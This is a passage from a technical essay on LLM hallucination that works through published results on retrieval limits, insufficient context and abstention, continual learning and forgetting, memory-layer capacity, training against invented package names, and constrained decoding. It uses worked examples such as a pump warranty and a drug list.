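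If an encoder turned each passage and each question into a single number, the search would rank passages by the product of the question's number and their own. A positive question number would rank the passages from largest to smallest, and a negative one would reverse the order. With four passages, the search could put either the two largest or the two smallest on top, but none of the other four pairs. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which allows far more combinations, but still not all of them.

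Weller and colleagues made this precise in a 2025 paper, *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. The proof starts from a table with a row for each question and a column for each passage, with +1 where the passage is relevant and −1 where it is not. For the search to succeed, each question needs a cut-off score with all its relevant passages above it and all the others below. If the vectors have $d$ numbers, the table of scores has rank at most $d$, which means every row is a weighted sum of at most $d$ basic rows. Subtracting each question's cut-off from its row gives a table of rank at most $d+1$, whose signs must match those in the relevance table. Some sign patterns need a rank higher than $d+1$, so no encoder with vectors of that length can reproduce them.

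With vectors of 1,024 numbers, for example, any store of at least 1,026 passages contains some set of passages that no question can rank above all the others. That set may be large and of no practical interest. With unlimited precision, four numbers per passage are enough to make every pair retrievable. One way to do this is to assign each passage a different number $t$ and the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. For any two passages $i$ and $j$, the polynomial $-(t-t_i)^2(t-t_j)^2$ reaches its maximum at exactly $t_i$ and $t_j$, and its non-constant coefficients form a question vector that retrieves those two passages.

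But a real encoder has to compute its vectors from text and store them with limited precision. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Its questions were simple, such as who likes apples, and each had two correct passages. The single-vector encoders they tested placed less than a fifth of the correct passages in their top 100 results, whereas BM25, an older word-matching method, found most of them. LIMIT suits BM25 because its questions and passages share key words, while customers often word things differently from the manual. The result is therefore a good reason to combine the two methods rather than replace encoders with BM25.

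### Passages that are relevant but insufficient

A search can also return a passage that is about the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. "The P-40 carries our standard warranty" is relevant to a question about the length of the warranty, but it does not give the length. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. The answer need not be true, so the old manual is sufficient context for the warranty question even though it leads to the wrong answer.

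They labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand, without looking at the reference answers. The passages were sufficient for 54.8% of the questions. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the models they tested.

| | Wrong, sufficient passages | Abstained, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
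| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

These results give $a \cdot r$ = 0.548 and $b$ = 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It answered 46% of the questions with insufficient passages and got about four fifths of those answers wrong, so $g$ is about 0.79. Its overall error rate was about 18%, and nine tenths of its errors came from questions with insufficient passages. GPT-4o's errors were split evenly between questions with sufficient and insufficient passages, so better search would have helped Claude much more than GPT-4o. Only 52 questions had insufficient passages, so a single question shifts the percentages of that group by about two points. Models have improved a great deal since 2024.

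Retrieved passages can make a model less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that fall is desirable, because documents let a model answer questions it could not answer before. But Joren and colleagues suspect that even insufficient context raises a model's confidence. If they are right, a failed search is worse than no search for some questions, because it lowers $b$.

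On three larger benchmarks, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. For others, the passage supplied one of the facts needed and the model knew the rest. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to recall the role. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers.

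### Passages that the model overrides or misreads

Westlaw's tool stated that the US Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that collateral counts as a return of part of the money lost in a fraudulent loan, when the court held the opposite. In another answer, the tool attributed a defendant's position on digital property to a court that had only been describing it. A user who clicks on such a citation will find a real case on the right subject, which makes the error harder to notice than an invented case.

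Some errors survive retrieval because the retrieved passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. A model that has seen a common rule thousands of times may apply it even when the passage states an exception.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to measure how often models fail to use what the search returns. They gave GPT-4o 500 questions chosen to strain its own knowledge, each with five Wikipedia passages found by BM25. They report that 67.3% of the responses had an "integration failure". In 42.8% of these failures, the model left out an important fact from the passages. In 24.3% it contradicted the passages, in 19.1% it wrongly blended facts from different passages, and in the rest it favoured less relevant information. Contradictions and wrong blends together made up about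 29% of all responses, which is a better guide than the 67.3% to how often the model misstated something.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how strongly the passages influenced the output. Factual accuracy, which they judged partly against the passages, rose from 67.1% at the lowest setting to 81.5% at the highest. But the model failed to combine the passages properly (an integration failure) in nearly the same share of responses, and its answers became less coherent.

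In their own remedy, the model writes one answer from its own knowledge, then a specially trained copy writes a second answer from the documents. The copy's training rewards the content of the documents and penalises the first answer. While the system writes the final answer, it finds the segment of the second answer closest to the current sentence and uses it to shift the model's internal state before each token. With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the share of claims unsupported by the reference documents was 35.8% without retrieval, 30.4% with ordinary retrieval and 13.2% with this method. In the model's reasoning mode, ordinary retrieval raised the rate slightly, from 32.9% to 34.7%, while this method lowered it to 18.4%.

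Despite the word "guaranteeing" in the paper's title, about one claim in eight remained unsupported at best. These claims are unfaithful to the documents, but not necessarily false. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the training penalises the model's own answer even when it is correct. This makes the model more faithful to its documents, which helps only if the documents are right.

### When to trust the model over the documents

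Ideally, a system would follow the documents only when they are better than the model's own knowledge. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, worked out the best rule for a simplified system. Each question is a point $x$ in space, and each answer is a label from a fixed list. The store contains questions with their answers. To answer a new question, the system can use the model's own probabilities or the answers to the $k$ nearest stored questions.

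The rule compares the loss from each option. If a question has one right answer, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to it, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The rule also needs a trust weight, which depends on the distances to the stored questions $U_{(1)}, \dots, U_{(k)}$:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert x - U_{(j)} \rVert^2}$$

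The weight is close to 1 if the stored questions are very similar to the new one and close to 0 if they are far away. The system should use the retrieved answers exactly when

$$\ell_{\text{retrieved}} + \zeta\,(1 - w) < \ell_{\text{model}}$$

where $\zeta$ sets the size of the penalty for distant evidence.

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20, while the retrieved answers give it 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. Let $\zeta$ be 2. If the stored questions are close, with $w = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.2 and the total is 0.42, well below 1.20, so the system should follow the retrieved answers. If they are distant, with $w = 0.4$, the penalty is 1.2 and the total is 1.42, above 1.20, so the system should rely on the model.

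Biau and Boyer tested the rule on images of handwritten digits. In place of a language model, they used a simple classifier deliberately trained on partly scrambled labels. The classifier alone was 93.3% accurate, retrieval alone was 94.4% accurate, and switching between them with the rule gave 95.4%. So choosing question by question can beat either source, though a digit classifier is very different from a chatbot. A real system would also have to estimate the losses, because calculating them requires the right answer.

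The trust weight $w$ measures only the distance between the new question and the stored one, so it stays close to 1 when the two are nearly identical but the stored answer is out of date. Biau and Boyer show that as the store grows, the retrieved answer for a question within its range converges on whatever the store contains, including any systematic falsehood, so collecting more documents of the same kind does not help. They also define a score for the risk of hallucination, which is high when the model's own answer differs from nearby evidence. A model whose own answer correctly gave the three-year warranty would get a high score if the store were full of old manuals.

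### Mistakes carried through repeated searches

Searching in a loop can raise $r$, but wrong conclusions that stay in the working memory can lead to more wrong conclusions. Mishra and colleagues class this risk as severe.

Suppose a customer asks whether the P-40 pump her plant ordered in 2023 is still under warranty. If the model mistakes the order date for the delivery date in its second step, it may do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong answer, and a later check of the arithmetic would not catch the mistake.

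Let $e$ be the chance of a new mistake in each round and $c$ the chance that a later round corrects it. If rounds are independent, the chance that at least one mistake survives $n$ rounds is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

With $e = 0.03$ and no correction, this is 14% after five rounds and 46% after twenty. If the system corrects half its mistakes, the figures are 7% and 26%. Real rounds are not independent, and some mistakes don't affect the answer. Even so, a long investigation needs either a very low error rate per round or a good chance of catching mistakes. Catching them is hard if the model that made them is also the one looking for them.

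### What better search, checking and abstention leave

Defenders of retrieval can reply that engineers can improve every quantity in the formula. They can add documents to raise $a$, combine search methods to raise $r$, use a stronger model to raise $u$, and make the system abstain more readily when the search fails. The reply is largely correct for a bounded domain, where the manufacturer can bring $a$ close to 1 and test every product. For open-ended queries, some of these improvements help much more than others. The table starts from the invented example with $a = 0.5$.

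| | Error over all questions | Abstention rate | Error over answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 17.9% | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| Perfect search and reading ($r = u = 1$) | 15.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Abstains on 95% of failed searches ($b = 0.95$) | 3.0% | 52.3% | 6.3% |
| Both | 1.5% | 47.5% | 2.9% |

Perfect search and reading lower the error rate by less than three percentage points, because neither can supply an answer that the store doesn't hold. Abstention lowers it much more, and also lowers the error rate among the questions the system answers. But the system then declines about half of all questions. In practice it would also decline some questions for which it had a good passage, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with 11.1% of such questions.

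A high $b$ is also hard to achieve. Joren and colleagues tried to teach a small model, Mistral 7B, to abstain by replacing a fifth of its training answers with "I don't know". On one benchmark, they made these replacements only where the passages were insufficient. The model then abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training as a whole had evidently made it more likely to answer. They tested only one small model, and the training run was unstable, so the result does not show that such training must fail.

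Leaving the model unchanged and adding a separate filter worked better. The filter combines the model's own estimate of its confidence with another model's judgement of whether the passages are sufficient, and withholds answers that score below a threshold. Compared with filtering on confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%, depending on the model and benchmark, though in some cases there was no gain. The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer but more accurate answers.

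Checking each claim against the retrieved passages mainly reduces the first term of the formula, since it can catch a misread holding or a figure from the wrong year. It can also stop a guess that no passage supports. But it can't catch an error in the passages themselves, because an answer that repeats the old manual accurately will pass. Catching that error requires a second source that disagrees with the manual, or a person who knows the warranty has changed.

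## Continual learning with added capacity

When a search fails, a model has to rely on what its weights contain, which continual learning can improve but retrieval cannot. After the pump manufacturer raises the P-40's warranty from two years to three, its engineers can train the model on text that gives the new term, so that it can answer without a document. The same training can make the model worse at questions it used to get right, and much of the research is about limiting that damage. Most of the models in these studies had no documents, so hallucination here means factual error unless a study defines it differently.

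### How a fact enters the weights

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The P-40 warranty lasts three years". After the word "lasts", the model gives a probability of 0.70 to "two", 0.10 to "three" and 0.20 to all other tokens together. The loss for this token is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. Training software calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

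$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The push on each token's score is the difference between its target probability and its current one. "Three" gets an upward push of 0.90 and "two" gets a downward push of 0.70. As repeated steps make "three" more likely, the pushes shrink.

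This makes "three" likely after that wording, but a customer might instead ask "How long am I covered?" In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with separate memory slots, so they could see which slots each sentence used. They found that paraphrases of one fact used partly different slots. Training on one wording therefore helps with a differently worded question only if it changes slots that the question also uses, which is why engineers train on many phrasings.

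Each weight also serves many other facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe the consequences with a simplified model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. A matrix $W$ links them, so that the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. A gradient step that teaches the model answer $a$ for a new subject $j$ also changes the score of every answer $y$ for an old subject $h$, by

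$$\eta \, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \times \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The part before the multiplication sign is the strength of the push. The part after it is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the push reaches the old subject.

In their example, the model learns that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. Suppose training raises the score of "Greece" by 4 for Bergadena, and the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7. The score of "Greece" for Milan then rises by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If "Italy" was ahead by 2.5 and its score stays the same, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.45, the rise would be 1.8 and the model would still answer "Italy".

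### How new facts damage old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge through new training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured it in Google's PaLM 2-S during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They tested what the model knew by asking each question with ten different prompts and sampling many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions about other facts.

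The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

$K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned every fact.

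In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on the facts it had known best was 95.6% when they stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the training set, but 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Neither helps the pump manufacturer, because the model still doesn't learn the new warranty.

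Kaplan and colleagues looked for a way to teach a model new facts without losing old ones. They fine-tuned small models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. They then tested the models on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

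| What training changed | New facts answered correctly | Old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with no unknown facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones.

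Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then train on all the facts with an extra penalty for differing from the copy:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \text{KL}(\text{copy} \,\|\, \text{model})$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the model still answered about 91% of the old facts correctly and learned nearly as many new ones. Methods that limit changes to the weights left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%. It makes sense to penalise changes in the output because a small change to the weights can make the model place Milan in Greece, while a large one may leave every answer the same. With 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, self-distillation also cut the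 fall in accuracy on old facts from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7.

Lack of room in the model does not seem to be the main reason that learning new facts damages old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. With a million city-like names such as Bergadena, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, although the model learned every new fact in both cases. If lack of room were the cause, the identifiers should have done about as much damage as the names. In a test with 10,000 places, the model forgot more when its internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities.

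The million answers contain only about 8 million bits of new information, while a model of this size could hold about 3 billion at the rate discussed below. Interference therefore starts well before new facts alone could fill a model, but the experiment does not show what happens when a model is full.

### Ways to add weights

Engineers can teach a model new material by retraining its existing weights, editing single facts, or adding new weights. Progressive neural networks, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, are an extreme case of adding weights. Each new task gets a new column of layers that can take input from the earlier columns, whose weights are frozen. Freezing them prevents the model from forgetting its old tasks, but the model grows with every new one.

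An adapter is much smaller. The most common kind, LoRA, adds a pair of narrow matrices to a layer and trains only those. Engineers can then merge the adapter into the original weights or keep it separate. This trains few weights, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) points out that an active LoRA adapter affects every token, so it can still disturb unrelated answers. In *Into the Unknown*, Ferdinan, Kocoń and Kazienko (2024) reduce this disturbance by training a new adapter in each round of learning. A router, which is a small classifier, turns on the most suitable adapter for each question or none at all, so old answers survive if it chooses correctly.

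Editing methods target one fact at a time. One of them, GRACE, leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a growing codebook to one layer. When the layer's internal state is close to a stored key, the codebook replaces the layer's output with one that leads to the corrected answer. *Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination* (Kollias, Das and Chaudhury, 2024) compares GRACE with Larimar, a model that has an external memory. The test used 238 biographies that GPT-3 had partly made up. For each invented sentence, the researchers gave the system the true next sentence from Wikipedia, then prompted it with the invented one.

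GRACE scored 0.49 and Larimar 0.39 for overlap with the real biography, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larimar's score rose to 0.72 when Kollias and colleagues quadrupled the length of the vector it reads from memory. But overlap is a weak test of truth. Both GRACE and the improved Larimar generated the false claim that John Russell Reynolds, a neurologist who died in 1896, became a Queen's Counsel, which GRACE dated to 1991 and Larimar to 1859.

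Two other designs add a large store of weights but use only a small part of it for each question. A bank of memory experts contains up to a million small adapters, and a memory layer contains a similar number of slots.

### One update to a sparse memory layer

Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. In one layer, they replaced the feed-forward part with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers, so the values add about a billion parameters. An update to teach the model one fact goes as follows:

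1. Software writes enough paraphrases of the fact to fill a batch of 64.
2. As the model reads each token, the memory layer compares the token's internal state with the keys and picks the 32 closest slots. It does this four times in parallel, each time with different keys. It then adds up the values of the chosen slots, giving closer matches more weight, and passes the result to the next layer.
3. Training software counts how often the batch used each slot and compares this with 1,000 batches of ordinary text. It ranks the slots by how specific they are to the new fact.
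4. A gradient step changes the values of the 500 highest-ranked slots. All the other weights in the model stay as they are.

The score in step 3 comes from document search, where it finds words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot $i$ it is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln \frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch used the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $b(i)$ is the number of those that used it. Suppose one slot receives 2% of the batch's lookups but also appears in 990 of the 1,000 background batches, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.0002. Another slot receives only 0.6% of the lookups but appears in four background batches. Its score is 0.032, so the update changes this slot and leaves the grammar slot alone.

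Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on Natural Questions, which they had not used in training. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse updates. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse updates as with the other methods. In similar tests on a stream of Wikipedia passages, sparse updates also caused much less forgetting.

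The percentages are relative to a low starting point, since the ordinary training runs that barely changed the model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions. F1 on the facts the model had just learned was a little over 0.7, so it still got many of them at least partly wrong. Lin and colleagues also used a different optimiser, the procedure that sets the size of each weight's change, for their own method. They report less forgetting even with the same optimiser, but the size of the advantage depends partly on which optimiser is used.

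It is also unclear how well the method scales. At 500 slots per fact, a million slots can hold only 2,000 facts if no facts share slots. The facts that Lin and colleagues examined needed as few as 25 to 100 slots each, but even at 25, the memory can hold only 40,000 facts without sharing. A company with a million facts would have to let them share slots, and the ranking protects only the slots used by ordinary text, so new facts could overwrite those the model learned earlier.

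Engineers also need a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* shows how to add one to an existing open-weight model. The resulting model learned trivia facts with less damage to its other abilities than ordinary fine-tuning caused.

### How much the added weights can hold

Choosing one of $n$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so a random ten-character product code made of letters and digits holds about 52. Rounding to 50, a million such codes need

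$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 50 \text{ bits}}{2 \text{ bits per parameter}} = 25 \text{ million parameters}$$

That is 2.5% of the billion parameters in the memory layer above. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, using 50 sentence templates for each attribute. They calculated how much information the models needed to store to reach their measured accuracy. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and designs, provided the training text stated each fact about 1,000 times.

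Other kinds of training give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on random data stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random data contain no patterns, so the models could only memorise them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. The table uses these results to estimate how many parameters the million product codes would need.

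| Training | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 14 million |
| Biographies, each fact stated 1,000 times | 2 | 25 million |
| Biographies, each fact stated 100 times | 1 | 50 million |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 64 million |
| Biographies, each fact stated 1,000 times, weights later compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 71 million |
| Biographies, each fact stated 100 times, seven eighths of the text is junk | 0.05 | 1 billion |

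The last row matters most for training on web text, which mixes useful facts with much junk. In that test, Allen-Zhu and Li recovered most of the lost capacity by putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, which raised capacity to about 0.5 bits per parameter.

Most of the resources therefore go to training. If each statement of a product code takes 20 tokens, stating a million codes 1,000 times each takes 20 billion tokens. None of these experiments measured a small set of weights added to a finished model, so a memory layer or adapter may have a higher or lower capacity than the table suggests.

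Estimates of how large a model must be to store broad knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 training passes. The estimates cover different collections and amounts of training. Both collections are finite, and open-ended queries go beyond them.

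### The claim that memory experts banish hallucination

Li, Consul and colleagues at the AI company Lamini argue in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) that models hallucinate because training stops too early. A model normally sees most of its training text once, which is enough to learn general patterns but not exact facts. They propose a bank of one million memory experts. For each question, the system selects perhaps 32 of them and trains those until the loss on the fact is almost zero, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

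They first fine-tuned two standard models, Llama 3 and Mistral, on questions with their true answers and on the same questions with random 32-character strings as answers. After about 100 passes, Llama 3's training loss was near zero in both cases, and its answers to unrelated questions were mostly unchanged. The memory-expert design memorised both kinds of answer just as quickly.

This is good evidence that a language model can memorise exact strings without losing its general abilities. But the models learned random strings as easily as true answers, so a training loss of zero means only that a model reproduces its training text. The training also did not correct the models' errors about facts outside the training set. When asked whether men and women have the same number of ribs, one model cited a study that supposedly found 2.3 to 3.4 more ribs in men, and the other said men have 14 ribs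 and women have 12.

Li and colleagues claim only that a model can stop hallucinating on "key facts" chosen in advance. They acknowledge that no model can know a random product ID absent from its training text, and say that a model with two billion added parameters could memorise at least a billion facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion facts would get 4 bits each, enough to choose among 16 possible answers but far too few to store a product ID.

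### Training a model to stop inventing package names

Training can also remove wrong answers without adding capacity. Models that write software sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two DeepSeek coding models to stop inventing Python packages. They counted a package name as a hallucination if it was missing from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

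The method has the model write code and list the packages it needs, then checks each name against a saved copy of the registry. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones, and keeps the rest of the text close to the model's earlier output. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. In one case, the probabilities of two invented names, "wsgi" and "asgi", fell towards zero while those of two valid alternatives rose.

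The share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in the 16-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The training both rewarded real names and penalised invented ones, and doing only one of these left the smaller model's rate of invented names at about 12%.

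Spracklen and colleagues chose prompts because they produce many invented package names, and their 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts. The results therefore show that the training works for new wordings of the same tasks, but it may not work for new tasks. The check also confirms only that a package exists, not that it suits the task or is safe. If an attacker registers an invented name before engineers save their copy of the registry, the training will reward that name.

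The method needs a complete list of valid answers, so Spracklen and colleagues exclude open-ended factual claims. With that list, a program could also check every answer as the model writes it. They argue that this check takes time on every request and works only where the list is available, while the trained model keeps its lower error rate anywhere.

### What extra capacity cannot supply

New weights contain no facts until training adds them. If the manufacturer launches a P-50 tomorrow, a model with a billion unused parameters still has no information about it, and may base its answers on the P-40. Ferdinan and colleagues propose a system in which a model identifies its own gaps. The model writes questions and answers each one several times. The system treats inconsistent answers as a sign of missing knowledge, finds the correct answers elsewhere and trains the model on them.

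Ferdinan and colleagues ran one round of the method with two models. Their "hallucination score" measures only how inconsistent the answers are. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.29, but the correctness of its answers, as rated by another model, rose only from 19% to 30%. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.42 and correctness stayed at 39%. Training made the models more consistent but not much more accurate. Ferdinan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses any falsehood a model repeats consistently.

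Added capacity also does not determine which version of a fact a model uses. After training on the three-year warranty, the model may answer "three" to questions worded like the training text and "two" to others, because it learned the old term from thousands of older pages. Ferdinan and colleagues' training method addresses part of this problem by marking the model's old answer as wrong and the new one as right. But if pumps sold before the change still have a two-year warranty, the model must keep the old version as well as the new one. It also needs the date of the change, which someone has to put into the training text.

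A stored fact is also useful only if the model can recall it when it is needed. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their models could answer direct questions about the people in the biographies and, after further fine-tuning, could compare two people's birthdays. Lin and colleagues tested only single facts, so their results don't show whether a model can combine a fact from its new memory with others. Suppose the question about the plant's 2023 pump requires three facts, and the model recalls each one 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, it recalls all three only 73% of the time, and it could still combine them incorrectly.

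In some of these failures, the model has probably stored the fact but does not recall it. Kaplan and colleagues cite recent studies in which models left out facts they had stored when they answered directly, but sometimes gave them after reasoning first. Reasoning first could help with questions that need several steps, but it cannot supply the P-50's specifications, which are not in the model's weights.

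## Constrained decoding: what a rule on the output can guarantee

Constrained decoding blocks outputs that break a rule, which can make some kinds of error impossible. It gives the model no new facts, and it does not block false answers that obey the rule. Hallucination here means factual error, including names of things that don't exist.

### How a mask works

Suppose a hospital's software asks a model which drug doctors usually try first for type 2 diabetes. It accepts only four answers: metformin (the correct one), metoprolol, methotrexate and warfarin. The software stores these names as a tree of tokens. Three of them start with "met" and then branch into "formin", "oprolol" and "hotrexate", while "war" leads only to "farin". At each step of the answer:

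1. The software checks which point in the tree the answer has reached.
2. It finds the tokens that can still lead to a complete name.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then picks a token.

If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token $v$ is

$$p_{\text{masked}}(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

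The table follows an answer with invented probabilities.

| | Token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | The | 0.50 | 0 |
| | met | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| | war | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| | all others | 0.15 | 0 |
| Second token, after "met" | formin | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| | azoril | 0.25 | 0 |
| | oprolol | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| | hotrexate | 0.05 | 0.07 |

After a complete name, the mask allows only the stop token. The probability of "metformin" is therefore 0.86 × 0.80, or about 0.69. The mask blocks "metazoril", an invented drug, but it also blocks "The", which could have started a correct sentence such as "The usual choice is metformin".

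A tree is enough for a list of names, but a programming language or JSON (a format that arranges data in named fields) needs a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid texts of any length. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how a parser reads the unfinished output and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide at the time. OpenAI now offers the method itself as "structured outputs".

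Tokens often end in the middle of a word, so the software also has to keep track of half-finished words. In a small language for operations on bits, for example, "bv" could still become "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor" (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Parser Already Knows*). Errors in this tracking can void the guarantee, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

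Instructing a model to use a format does not guarantee that it will. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked six open-weight models for answers in JSON and three other formats. With the instruction alone, 55.7% of the outputs were valid, compared with 92.2% when a mask also enforced the format. Even a correct mask can fall short of 100%, because it ensures only that the output so far can still become valid. If the model reaches its length limit before it closes the last bracket, the output is invalid.

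Other decoding methods favour some outputs without forbidding any. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, and minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several answers and picks the one that agrees best with the rest. The method of Zhao and colleagues steers the text towards retrieved documents. All of these can lower the error rate, but the model can still output an invented drug name.

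### Where the blocked probability goes

Take a harder question, with the following probabilities for the whole answer:

| | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 30% | 46% |
| False answer on the list | 35% | 54% |
| Drug that does not exist | 25% | 0% |
| Malformed text | 10% | 0% |
| Total error | 70% | 54% |

The mask removes 35% of the probability and rescales the remaining 65%, so the probability of the true answer rises from 0.30 to about 0.46 and that of the false answer on the list rises from 0.35 to about 0.54. Total error falls by 16 percentage points, even though this false answer becomes much more likely. The ratio between the two answers stays the same, and a system that always chose the most likely answer would give the false one with or without the mask.

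Whether the hospital gains from the mask depends on what would have happened to the blocked answers. If other software already rejects malformed text and unknown drugs, the unmasked system gives a false answer to 35% of questions and no answer to another 35%. The masked system answers every question, and 54% of its answers are false. The unmasked system has the same error rate on the 65% of questions it answers. The mask therefore replaces failures that the hospital could detect with a mixture of true answers and errors that look normal.

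Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask never lowers the chance of a true answer that the rule permits. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, before rescaling. The probability of a permitted answer $Y$ with $T$ tokens becomes

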